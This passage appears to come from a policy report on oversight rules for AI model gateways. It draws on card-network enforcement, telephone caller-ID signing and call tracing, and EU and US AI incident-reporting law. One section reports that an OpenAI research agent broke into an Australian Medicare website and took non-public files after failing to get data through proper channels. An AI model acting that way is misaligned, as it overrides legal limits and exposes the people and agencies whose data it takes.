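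On January 9, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). That made the card schemes' position more awkward, because customers could now pay for the feature by card. Reporters at The Verge found that free accounts could still make some of these images.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that a British regulator opened an inquiry and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

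No card scheme has publicly cut off X or xAI over the images. The schemes could argue that they had no need to intervene because X restricted the feature within weeks, but the problem continued. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a Canadian child-protection center's finding that Grok was still generating banned content. *When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) pointed out that anyone could still buy access to Grok for $40 a month.

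### Do payment companies spare large sellers?

Lopatto, in *Payment Processors' CSAM Enforcement Weakened*, contrasts the card companies' inaction over Grok with their earlier aggressiveness. Payment companies have not consistently cut off small sellers while sparing large ones. 404 Media found that Stripe handled payments for Mage, a small AI image site, while Mage hosted sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

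| Seller | Size | Card payments | What the seller changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | Large, with 42 billion visits in 2019 | Stopped | Removed millions of videos |
| Steam | Large | Continued | Removed some adult games |
| X, for Grok | Large | No known interruption | Restricted image editing after a public outcry |
| Civitai | Smaller | Stopped, then returned on a separate site | Banned images of real people |
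| itch.io | Smaller | Continued | Hid all adult games |
| Mage | Smaller | Continued during 404 Media's investigation | Left many of the images up |

Two of the three large sellers kept the ability to take card payments, and so did two of the three smaller ones. Six well-known cases are too few to establish a pattern, but size alone does not explain who was cut off.

Size may still have helped larger platforms get better terms. Steam removed particular games, while itch.io hid a whole category. Platforms also differ in how much lawful business a cut-off would disrupt. Pornhub and Civitai depended heavily on the kind of content in dispute, whereas X sells subscriptions and advertising unrelated to Grok's images. Musk's political influence may also have made payment companies cautious, but its effect is hard to separate from that of X's size.

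A lawsuit against Visa may produce better evidence. Serena Fleites sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in 2021, saying that sexual videos of her as a child had appeared on Pornhub. Visa argued that her claims would "upend the financial and payment industries," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (2022). A judge dismissed the claims against Visa in 2025, but in July 2026 he allowed revised claims under trafficking and unfair-competition law to proceed.

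The plaintiffs allege, according to Payments Dive, that Visa excused Pornhub's parent company, MindGeek, from its standards because MindGeek generated so many payments. They have not proved this. If they do, Pornhub will be an example of a large seller that Visa protected for years before cutting it off.

### What a gateway should expect

A gateway's safety certificates would also go out of date. If the gateway tests each host every 90 days, and a faulty update is equally likely to disable a host's filters on any day, the fault would go unnoticed for an average of 45 days. Weekly tests would cut that to three and a half days. A gateway can test this often because it only has to send requests, while a PCI assessor has to examine a company's systems.

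Checking stored data would still require occasional audits, and these should cover more than the machines that run the models. Together AI, for example, lost customers' prompts that it had saved for software testing.

If a common body fined gateways for their hosts' failures, the gateways would probably pass the fines down, as Genesco's banks did. A $500,000 fine would equal 50 days of sales for a host that earns $10,000 a day through OpenRouter. OpenAI's models bring in that much there in less than two hours. The body could make fines fairer by setting them in proportion to sales. It could also hold the money in a separate account until an independent reviewer had heard from the host that would ultimately pay.

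Campaigners would probably also ask a gateway to remove lawful models. OpenRouter is especially exposed because its owner, Stripe, must follow the card schemes' rules and was one of the companies that itch.io was trying to satisfy. If a baseline let the gateway remove anything that harmed its reputation, such demands would be hard to refuse. The baseline should instead list the serious crimes it covers. Each removal notice should name the rule and the organization that made the decision, so the host knows where to appeal.

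Removing a provider as large as OpenAI would be expensive, but a gateway can be more selective than a card scheme that cuts off a whole merchant. If one company's image model failed a safety test, the gateway could remove that model and keep selling the company's text models. The company might still threaten to withdraw all its models. Publishing the pass mark in advance and making removal automatic would help the gateway resist that threat, but only if its operator could not change the pass mark whenever a valuable provider failed.

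## How do telephone networks bind rival carriers, and where does that break down?

Visa and Mastercard can expel a bank because each runs its own network and chooses its members, but nobody runs the whole telephone network. Thousands of carriers own a piece of it or resell someone else's service, and US law requires many of them to connect with their rivals. Rules against illegal calls therefore have to bind companies that, much like gateways in a chain, did not choose each other.

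### The duty to connect

Suppose one carrier has 10 million customers and a newcomer has 1,000. If the large carrier refuses to connect calls between them, its customers lose contact with 1,000 people, while the newcomer's customers lose contact with 10 million. Few people would stay with the newcomer, so a dominant carrier could ruin a rival just by refusing its calls.

Congress set rules for connecting rival carriers in 1996, when it added sections 251 and 252 to the Communications Act. The U.S. Code's *Interconnection* (2015) requires every telecommunications carrier to connect "directly or indirectly" with the others. It puts heavier duties on the established local companies, which must negotiate in good faith and connect any carrier that asks. Small rural carriers can get exemptions, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*.

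Section 252 of the U.S. Code lets an established phone company and a newcomer agree on their own contract terms, with an itemized list of charges. If they still disagree after about four and a half months, either can ask the state regulator to set the terms.

A carrier therefore can't always disconnect a rival it distrusts, whereas Mastercard can disconnect a bank for damaging its reputation. The carrier needs a legal reason, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, has had to write rules that provide one.

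Many of the companies behind illegal calls sell internet calling and may not count as telecommunications carriers under section 251. They usually buy their connection from a carrier, which has more freedom to refuse them than to refuse another carrier. But that carrier earns money from their calls, and once it accepts the calls, it passes them to the next carrier mixed with legitimate ones.

Gateways have no comparable duty to list a provider or accept another gateway's traffic. They can exclude a careless company more easily than a carrier can, but they can also exclude a rival for selfish reasons.

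### One call, four carriers

Spoofing means making a phone display a number the caller has no right to use. The main US defense is STIR/SHAKEN, a caller-ID attestation system in which a carrier signs a statement of how sure it is that a caller may use the number shown. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how the system works.

Suppose a scammer calls Daniel and displays his bank's number:

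1. The scammer's call center sends the call to Carrier 1, which sold it phone service. Carrier 1 attaches a signed statement containing its own name, the number shown and a level of confidence: A, B or C.
2. Carrier 1 hands the call to Carrier 2, a wholesaler. Carrier 2 may accept it only if Carrier 1 appears in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of phone companies.
3. Carrier 2 passes the call and the statement to Carrier 3, which must make sure that Carrier 2 is in the database.
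4. Carrier 3 delivers the call to Carrier 4, Daniel's mobile company. Carrier 4 checks the signature against a key that Carrier 1 has published. It then weighs the level with other evidence, such as the number's recent calling pattern, and connects the call, labels it as likely spam or blocks it.

The table shows what each level means. Its last column comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls that reached hundreds of carriers using the company's software. Robocalls are automated calls, usually with a recorded message.

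| Level | Does the signing carrier know its customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.6% |
| B | Yes | No | 3.8% |
| C | No, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B | No | 7.8% |

An honest Carrier 1 would sign Daniel's call with a B, because it knows the call center but has no evidence that the call center is allowed to use the bank's number. The level is useful on average, since calls signed with an A were only about a fifth as likely to be robocalls as those signed with a C.

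But Carrier 1 grades its own customer. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a right to use a number, with only a warning that the carrier's reputation may depend on how careful it is. A carrier that sells calls in bulk has an obvious incentive to grade generously.

Honest carriers can also lack the information they need. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record that the numbers belong to the business. Or the caller may have bought service from a reseller, so the carrier that signs the call knows only the reseller. To address the first problem, the FCC proposes letting the company that supplied the numbers issue a certificate the caller can show other carriers.

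### Registration and removal

To register in the database, a carrier describes its business, states whether it signs calls, and uploads a plan for preventing illegal ones. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, reports more than 11,000 filings.

If the FCC removes a carrier, all others must stop accepting calls directly from it, which comes close to disconnecting it. Because every carrier must refuse those calls, a strict carrier does not lose business to a laxer rival, whereas a strict gateway might.

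The FCC can also penalize carriers that ignore the rule. In April 2026 it proposed fining Voxbeam for carrying calls from a foreign company that was not in the database.

The FCC usually takes weeks to remove a carrier. For ordinary defects, it first notifies the carrier, then orders it to fix the problem or explain itself within 14 days, and removes it only after that. For willful violations, the FCC gives one notice and 10 days, which it now proposes to cut to five.

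The largest removals came in August 2025. The FCC removed 185 companies on August 6, and on August 25 the FCC (2025) announced that it had removed over 1,200 more. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) reports that other carriers had two business days to stop taking calls from the removed companies, and estimates that the two groups made up 13.7 percent of all filings.

Removals since then have been much smaller. The FCC removed just over 1,400 filings between the start of 2025 and July 2026, 1,388 of them through the two August orders. One later order removed 12 companies that had failed to answer traceback requests. The FCC removed Belthrough in March 2026 for ignoring a notice about suspected illegal calls, and SK Teleco in June after it failed to answer 16 tracebacks properly. In March it provisionally let 35 removed companies back, on condition that they corrected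 their filings.

The August total probably overstates the effect on illegal calls, because the FCC removed those companies for incomplete paperwork. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the signing system, compared its own members with more than 2,000 companies that the FCC had listed for removal in December 2024 and found 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025, only seven carriers had lost the right to sign calls because the FCC had deleted their filings. Some of the others had a second filing under another name, and some quickly filed again with the FCC's help.

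Dishonest carriers can also return under a new name. The FCC suspects that some people register idle companies so that a removed carrier can immediately start again through one of them. It is considering requiring a bank letter of credit, which a shell company would struggle to obtain.

An AI host that owns its hardware can't reappear this easily, but a company that only resells other hosts' endpoints could, because it needs little more than a website and a few accounts. A gateway could ask such companies for a deposit, or list only providers that run the models themselves.

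Under the rules' one exception to removal, other carriers must still accept emergency calls from a removed carrier. The FCC is also considering whether to give the removed carrier's customers time to switch carriers. A hospital whose software depends on a small gateway would need similar notice if larger gateways stopped accepting that gateway's requests.

### Tracing a call back

When Daniel reports the call, the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which the telephone industry runs under FCC oversight, can look for the source. It asks Carrier 4 who delivered the call, then asks Carrier 3, and continues until a carrier names its own customer.

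FCC rules give each carrier 24 hours to answer a trace request, and longer if it arrives outside business hours. If all four carriers took the full time, tracing Daniel's call would take at least four days. Tracing a call through ten carriers could take two working weeks, and the scammer may have moved on by then.

Many tracebacks may be much faster, because some carriers answer automatically. But in July 2026 the FCC was still asking the industry how long a typical traceback takes, and how long it would take if every carrier joined the automated system.

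A signature can shorten a traceback because it identifies the carrier that signed the call. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the originating carrier had signed the call in 65 percent of that year's tracebacks. ITG traces only suspected illegal calls, so this figure does not apply to calls in general.

Some signatures point to the wrong company. In about 1,000 tracebacks, an A-level or B-level signature came from a carrier further along the route, although the standard reserves those levels for the carrier that puts the call onto the network. In other cases, the signing carrier did not appear on the route. A few carriers signed with certificates that the system had already revoked.

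About 75 tracebacks involved a spoofed number with an A-level signature. About 45 involved such calls from a hacked calling platform, so dishonesty does not explain all of the false signatures. Similarly, an attacker who stole an honest gateway's key could give their own requests a good label.

ITG also found 30 or more new companies in its tracebacks every month, some of which had registered with another company's stolen identity. About half of tracebacks ended abroad in 2020, but fewer than a tenth did in 2025. Fewer illegal calls may be coming from abroad, or foreign callers may have learned to register as American, since ITG relies on what companies report about themselves.

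### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call telling them not to vote in it. The voice sounded like President Biden's, but the settlement published by the FCC (2024) explains that AI had generated it.

According to CyberScoop, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, planned the calls and hired Life Corporation, a marketing company in Texas. Life sent calls through Lingo Telecom, which signed them and passed them on. Lingo reported carrying 3,978 calls, while the authorities put the total at about 9,581.

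Lingo signed the calls with an A-level attestation, but the number shown on voters' phones belonged to a local political figure who had nothing to do with the calls, according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI to Generate Voice*. Lingo knew Life but had not checked whether Life's customers could use that number. It relied on Life's assurance that Life had a verified connection to the numbers it used.

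The signature proved that Lingo had signed the calls, which made it hard for Lingo to deny its part in them, but it did not prove that Kramer was allowed to use the number. Even an accurate A rating would not have shown whether the voice was real. If Kramer had displayed his own number, Lingo could have correctly signed calls carrying the same fake recording with an A.

Signed answers from AI hosts would have the same limit, since a valid signature does not make an answer safe.

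A false A-level attestation can be worse than no signature because it makes other carriers less suspicious. The FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine in May and argued that Lingo's label had made the spoofing harder for others to detect. Lingo settled for $1 million in August, or about $250 for each call it carried.

Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) lists the other terms. Lingo must use independent records to confirm the identity and line of business of every customer and every carrier that sends it calls. It may give a call an A-level attestation only when it supplied the caller's number itself.

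The FCC accused Lingo of breaking the signing rules, so it did not have to prove that Lingo knew what was in the recording. A baseline for gateways could likewise make it a violation to label a user as verified without checking, whether or not the gateway's operator knew what the user was planning.

The FCC has since proposed a standard fine of $1,000 for each call with an improper signature. At that rate, Lingo's calls would have cost it almost $4 million.

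### False signatures since Lingo

Other carriers still give false assurances. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half had an A or B attestation. This is an imperfect measure of false signing, because a carrier that gives a B doesn't vouch for the number and so may be honest.

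Invalid numbers provide a cleaner test, because no caller can have the right to use one. TNS, which analyzes calls for carriers, examined calls from such numbers in the first half of 2025. It told the FCC that some of the largest carriers had given an A attestation to about 8 percent of them, and that smaller carriers had done so for 57 percent.

In August 2026, the ten signing carriers with the highest share of robocalls in TransNexus' ranking signed 71 percent of their calls with an A, the highest attestation level. The figure was 89.4 percent a year earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), which advises companies that screen calls to consider each signing carrier's record as well as the attestation level.

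STI-GA could stop a dishonest carrier from signing by revoking its credentials. In 2025 it revoked the credentials of 99 carriers that had not paid their fees and 99 that had not supplied the revenue data used to set those fees. Sixty of them later paid or sent the data and returned.

But according to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently revoked a carrier's credentials for false signatures on its own initiative. It has acted after FCC enforcement, and some carriers corrected the problem after complaints and kept or regained their credentials. It has also never removed a company that issues signing certificates, although FCC staff have heard that some of these companies supply an unusually large share of the carriers that sign falsely.

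The FCC suggests STI-GA relies too much on formal complaints and may be too forgiving. Carriers fund STI-GA and sit on its board, which may also make it reluctant to punish them. STI-GA can identify an unpaid fee from its own records, but it has to investigate to find a false signature.

Its fees give carriers no reason to sign honestly, either. They range from $450 to $97,500 a year depending on revenue, so a carrier that signs thousands of spoofed calls pays the same as an honest one with the same revenue. Visa's monitoring fees, by contrast, rise with the number of fraud reports and disputes.

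The FCC wants STI-GA to investigate applicants more thoroughly. At present a carrier needs a revenue form, a company number and an entry in the database, and nobody checks whether it is a real business. The FCC would also require STI-GA to act on evidence from ITG and call-screening companies, and asks whether 10 business days is long enough. A body overseeing several gateways could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing in advance that certain test results lead to suspension.

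### Calls that arrive unsigned

In August 2026, 54.8 percent of the calls in TransNexus's data still had a signature when they reached the recipient's carrier. This was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from 38 percent the previous September. One likely reason is an FCC rule that made carriers sign with their own certificates instead of another company's. More than 550 carriers joined the signing system in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900.

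TNS (2026) found that the largest US carriers signed 85 percent of the traffic between them in 2025, but smaller carriers signed only 17.5 percent of the traffic between them.

It is harder to tell whether people now receive fewer illegal calls. Robocalls made up 3.2 percent of all calls in TransNexus's August data, and some of those were legal. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* (In Compliance Magazine) counts 906,622 informal complaints to the FCC from 2020 to 2024, or about 500 a day. That is well below the previous report's total, but some people may have stopped complaining.

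Many signatures disappear on the way because STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, and some carriers still use older equipment. If Carrier 3 has such equipment, Daniel's call will reach Carrier 4 unsigned, even if the other three have upgraded.

Losses compound over a long route. A call that crosses four carriers has three handovers. If each handover preserves the signature 82 percent of the time, only 55 percent of signed calls arrive with the signature intact. That happens to match TransNexus's figure, though some of the unsigned calls in its data never had a signature.

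TransNexus suspects, in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, that some carriers deliberately send calls through old equipment that drops the signatures, to hide that they signed them. This benefits a carrier with a bad record if other carriers treat unsigned calls better than calls signed in its name.

Engineers have developed two ways to close the gap. One fits the caller-ID information into the signals old networks already exchange. The other sends the signed statement separately over the internet, and the receiving carrier matches it to the call.

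In April 2025 the FCC proposed making carriers with older networks use at least one such method. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID* (2025) reports that these carriers would have two years to comply. ATIS, the industry body that wrote both standards, objected that a standard alone is not a sufficient basis for regulation. Companies were still submitting arguments to the FCC in February 2026.

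### SS7 and the stolen bank codes

Older networks often use Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), the set of messages that carriers' equipment exchanges to set up calls, find mobile phones and deliver texts. SS7 has a more basic weakness, which is that it has no built-in way to prove who sent a message or why. Engineers designed it in the 1970s, when there were few carriers and most were national monopolies or tightly regulated companies. They assumed that anyone able to send a message was a trustworthy carrier.

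International roaming relies on carriers trusting each other. When a German customer lands in Spain, a Spanish carrier tells the customer's German carrier that the phone is now on its network. The German carrier then sends the customer's calls and texts there. A criminal who gains access to the system through any carrier in the world can send the same kind of message about a phone that never left Germany.

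In January 2017 criminals used this weakness to steal from German bank customers. They already had the customers' bank logins, but the banks also required a one-time code sent by text. The criminals used a foreign carrier's access to redirect the texts, then used the codes to approve transfers from the accounts. O2-Telefónica, the customers' mobile company, confirmed the attack and blocked the foreign carrier.

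The banks and O2 could each have followed their own security rules and still failed to prevent the theft, because O2's network trusted a message from a company that neither of them supervised.

Researchers had publicly demonstrated such attacks in 2014, and the main fix was already known. A carrier can filter incoming messages, rejecting types that no outsider should send and checking whether the rest are plausible. For example, it can reject a message that places a phone in Madrid ten minutes after the phone was in Munich.

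The filters spread slowly for several reasons. A carrier pays for its own filter, but when a bank customer loses money, the customer or the bank bears the loss. A filter that is too strict can cut off paying customers abroad. And no regulator has authority over every carrier, so a carrier that sells access to criminals may face no penalty at home.

Replacing SS7 is also slow because a carrier has to keep it as long as its partners need it. Newer 5G networks have better protection between carriers, but many still connect to older networks.

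Banks could solve their part of the problem sooner by sending codes through an app instead of by text. Similarly, a shop can check large refunds itself instead of relying on every gateway in the chain.

### Passing labels through several gateways

When a company's internal gateway sends a request on to OpenRouter, only the internal gateway may know which employee it came from. It could attach a label like those on phone calls:

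| Label | What the first gateway asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It has checked the individual user's identity |
| B | It knows which application sent the request, but not the individual |
| C | It knows neither, perhaps because the request came from a relay |

Only the first gateway should be able to assign an A or a B, and it should sign the label with its own key. The label would need to include only a user code, not a name.

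OpenRouter should check the A labels it receives. It could pick 100 A-labeled users at random and ask the first gateway to show how it verified them. If 5 percent of the labels were false, a sample of 100 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one false label. A dishonest gateway could forge its records, so OpenRouter could also open test accounts there under invented identities. Any A on those accounts would be false, just like an A on an invalid phone number.

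Requests that arrive without a label should get the strictest treatment, such as lower spending limits and closer screening. A gateway would then gain nothing by removing a bad label.

Removal also has to cover indirect traffic. The database rule applies only to direct connections, so if Carrier 2 breaks it by taking a removed carrier's calls, Carrier 3 is still allowed to accept those calls from Carrier 2. Similarly, if OpenRouter cut off a small gateway for tolerating abuse, that gateway could send its requests through a larger one that OpenRouter still accepted. To prevent this, the signed label should identify the first gateway, and every later gateway should refuse requests that originated at a removed one.

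Finally, a few careless carriers can account for most illegal calls. ZipDX, a conference-calling company, told the FCC that 25 carriers were responsible for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analyzed, and 45 carriers for 90 percent. Those 45 carriers make up about 0.4 percent of the companies in the database.

An average score would hide this problem. Suppose 20 gateways adopt the same baseline, and 19 of them catch 95 percent of abusive users while the other catches 10 percent. The group would catch about 91 percent of abusive users if those users chose a gateway at random, but only 10 percent if they all found the weakest gateway and moved there.

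## Could a gateway run common logging and incident rules?

Investigators can trace a request back to its user only if each company on the route has kept a record of it. Phone companies keep call records for billing, and gateways likewise need to record who sent how many tokens to which endpoint. But some customers pay for zero data retention (ZDR) because they want no record of what they wrote, and investigators often need that text.

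The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it acknowledge that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of it.

### Keeping less than the full text

Suppose someone uses a coding app at 2:03 p.m. on March 3 to ask a model for a script that locks every file on a company's network. The gateway could log the request without keeping a readable copy of every conversation.

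A gateway could keep only metadata, such as the account, the user code, the time, the endpoint and the number of tokens. An investigator could prove that a user sent 300 tokens to a particular host at 2:03 and received 6,000 back, but not what the text said. Metadata can still be sensitive. If a law firm's requests jump from 50 a night to 5,000, someone reading the logs might guess that one of its clients is about to announce a merger.

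The gateway or host could also store only the text that a filter flags, and keep it for a short time. The hypothetical filter described earlier would flag about 101,000 of 100 million requests, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The stored text would show exactly what the user asked and what the model answered. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with every message, so a flagged request would often include the earlier messages too. But no text would be kept from the 50 harmful requests that the filter missed, and skilled attackers probably sent many of those.

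The gateway could encrypt its logs so that it can keep everything but no one can read it alone. It could split the key between three parties, such as itself, an outside auditor and a representative of its customers, so that any two of them can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The gateway picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the parties the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), then erases the key. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. For any possible key, there is a line that passes through a given single point, so a party with only one point learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

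If the gateway makes a new key for each account every day, opening one customer's log for March 3 reveals nothing about anyone else. After 30 days the parties destroy their pieces of the key, which makes every copy of the log unreadable, including forgotten backups. But encrypting the log does not stop a thief who copies requests as they arrive, as one did at a host in October.

Fingerprints of each prompt and answer reveal even less, because nobody can work backwards from them to the text. If police later find the conversation on a suspect's laptop, they can use the fingerprints to show that exactly this text passed through the gateway at 2:03. They need an exact copy, because changing a single character breaks the match. A thief could test guesses against stolen fingerprints, so the gateway should use a secret key to calculate the fingerprints.

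| Record | What an investigator could prove | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who used which endpoint, when and how much | Customers' habits |
| Flagged text | The full content of requests that the filter caught | Mostly harmless text that looked suspicious |
| Encrypted text | The full content of any request, if two key holders agree | Unreadable text, unless the thief also steals two pieces of the key |
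| Fingerprints | That text found elsewhere passed through at a certain time | Nothing readable, if the secret key is safe |

A baseline could require metadata and fingerprints for all traffic, because neither contains the text that ZDR customers want to protect. It could also require flagged text from every endpoint outside strict ZDR. It would have to name the outside services that models use, too. OpenRouter notes that its retention tiers cover only model providers, while search engines and code sandboxes follow their own policies.

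### How late a victim can learn of an incident

How long to keep these records depends on how long incidents go unnoticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
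|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into the Medicare site and took both public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

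*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay in revealing the breach. Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the agency then took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office.

A gateway would not have helped here, because the agent was OpenAI's own, but the timing matters for any logging rule. A 30-day log would have expired more than three weeks before OpenAI's recorded discovery. Some of the thefts Dragos found had gone on for months. A baseline could therefore require keeping text for 30 days but metadata and fingerprints for six months. It should also require every company to name an incident contact available at any hour.

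### The law in December 2026

The main AI incident-reporting laws in the EU and the United States apply to companies that develop models or sell AI systems:

| Rules | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that offers the system under its own name | Immediately after linking the system to a serious incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
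| EU AI Act and code of practice, most advanced models | The model's developer | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role | Already in force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | 15 days after discovery | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers | 72 hours after they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred | January 1, 2027 |

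High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products. Under the European Union's *Article 19*, the company that provides such a system must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. According to *Record keeping*, a guide to the AI Act, businesses that use the system must also keep logs for at least six months. They must report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) sets a 15-day limit for the provider's own incident reports.

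The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter with an earlier start date, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those do not apply yet. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

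For the most advanced general-purpose models, the AI Act already requires developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers who sign the code of practice accept different deadlines for different harms:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
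- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must describe the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, as far as the developer knows them, so a developer that kept no text may be able to provide little detail.

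The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only the most serious cases, which it calls critical safety incidents. They include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

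New York copied these definitions and the 24-hour rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires anyone to keep prompts.

None of these rules would clearly have made OpenAI warn Australia sooner. The breach caused no known injuries, so it probably falls outside both states' definitions. The EU code's five-day limit covers cyberattacks, but it is doubtful that this includes an internal agent's attack on an Australian website. Even where the limits apply, they start at discovery, so they could not have shortened the first 54 days. The reports also go to regulators, who might not tell the victim.

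### The gateway's legal status

California and New York regulate whoever trained the model, so neither a gateway that only forwards requests nor a host that only runs someone else's model has a duty to report. Google, which both develops models and sells them through a cloud catalogue, does have duties for its own models. Both states also accept reports from the public, so any gateway can report an incident voluntarily. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

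The EU's position is less clear because the AI Act has no category for gateways. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A marketplace that lists other companies' models under their developers' names is probably not a provider, but it might be if it sold a model under its own brand.

Article 25 of the Act may be the best fit. It covers companies that supply tools or services for someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. A recruitment company that screens applicants through OpenRouter might need such an agreement from December 2027. The agreement could naturally include a promise to report incidents, but it would protect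 only customers with high-risk systems.

A gateway's incident rules would therefore have to come mainly from its own contracts. Those contracts could also cover hosts and smaller incidents that the law doesn't.

### One incident, four companies

Suppose that in December 2026 someone in Germany uses the coding app to get the file-locking script. The app sends the request to a gateway, which passes it to a host running an advanced open-weight model. The host's filter flags the answer only after the user has received it. The next day, an analyst at the host confirms that the script is dangerous and blocks that user code. The gateway treats the block as a failed request and sends the user's next question to another host. On day 9, the script locks a German hospital's files.

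| | Hour 1 | Day 2 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The user's email address and the chat | The same | The same, if the user has not deleted the chat |
| Gateway | Account, user code, time, endpoint and token count | One failed request | The same |
| Host | An automatic flag and the saved text | That the script is dangerous, but not who the user is | The same |
| Developer | Nothing | Nothing | News reports of an attack |
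| Hospital | Nothing | Nothing | That someone attacked it, but not how they got the script |

By day 2, the companies together have almost everything an investigator needs. But nobody combines it, and no AI law requires them to, partly because the host did not train the model and the coding app is not a high-risk system. If the attack counts as a disruption of critical infrastructure, the code of practice gives the developer two days to report it, but only from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model played a part. The attack is too small for California's law, and New York's has not yet taken effect. The hospital probably has to report the attack under other laws, but it knows nothing about the model.

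### The same incident with common rules

Now suppose the gateway's contracts require a host to report such a discovery within 24 hours. The gateway then gives the incident a number, which every company uses in its own records and messages. It also traces the request back, much as phone companies trace a call. If each company takes all the time it is allowed, events unfold like this:

1. **Day 3:** The host tells the gateway what happened and gives it the user code.
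2. **Day 4:** The gateway sends the incident number to the app, the developer and the model's other hosts. Its records show that the user moved to a second host, so it asks that host to check its own flags.
3. **Day 5:** The app matches the code to an account, suspends it and preserves the chat. It can give the user's name to the police without giving it to the gateway.

The user already has the script, so the attack on day 9 may still happen. But the police may know the user's name by then, and the other hosts will have had five days to block similar requests. If the hospital's investigators recover the script, the host can compare it with the saved answer. If the two match on day 15, the developer would learn that its model was involved and would have to report to the AI Office by day 17.

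These rules help much less if nobody notices the request on day 2. Tracing would then start only when the police found the chat, perhaps months later, and would depend on the six-month metadata.

The rules also need a high threshold. At the invented rate used earlier, 1,000 harmful requests in 100 million, OpenRouter's 570 million daily requests would produce about 5,400 correct flags a day. If the average abusive user triggered 20 flags, grouping them by user would leave about 270 incidents a day. That is still too many to investigate thoroughly, so the 24-hour rule should cover only usable help with serious crimes.

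A gateway can partly check whether hosts obey the rule by sending harmful test requests under an invented user code. A host that blocks the code has noticed the problem, so if it reports nothing within 24 hours, it has broken the rule.

### One store of everyone's prompts

If the gateway kept all the text itself, it could investigate faster and search for misuse that a criminal had split between several providers, as with the login page, email and form-storing program in the earlier example. But at OpenRouter's pace in late November, a 30-day store would hold more than 1,000 trillion tokens of customers' text.

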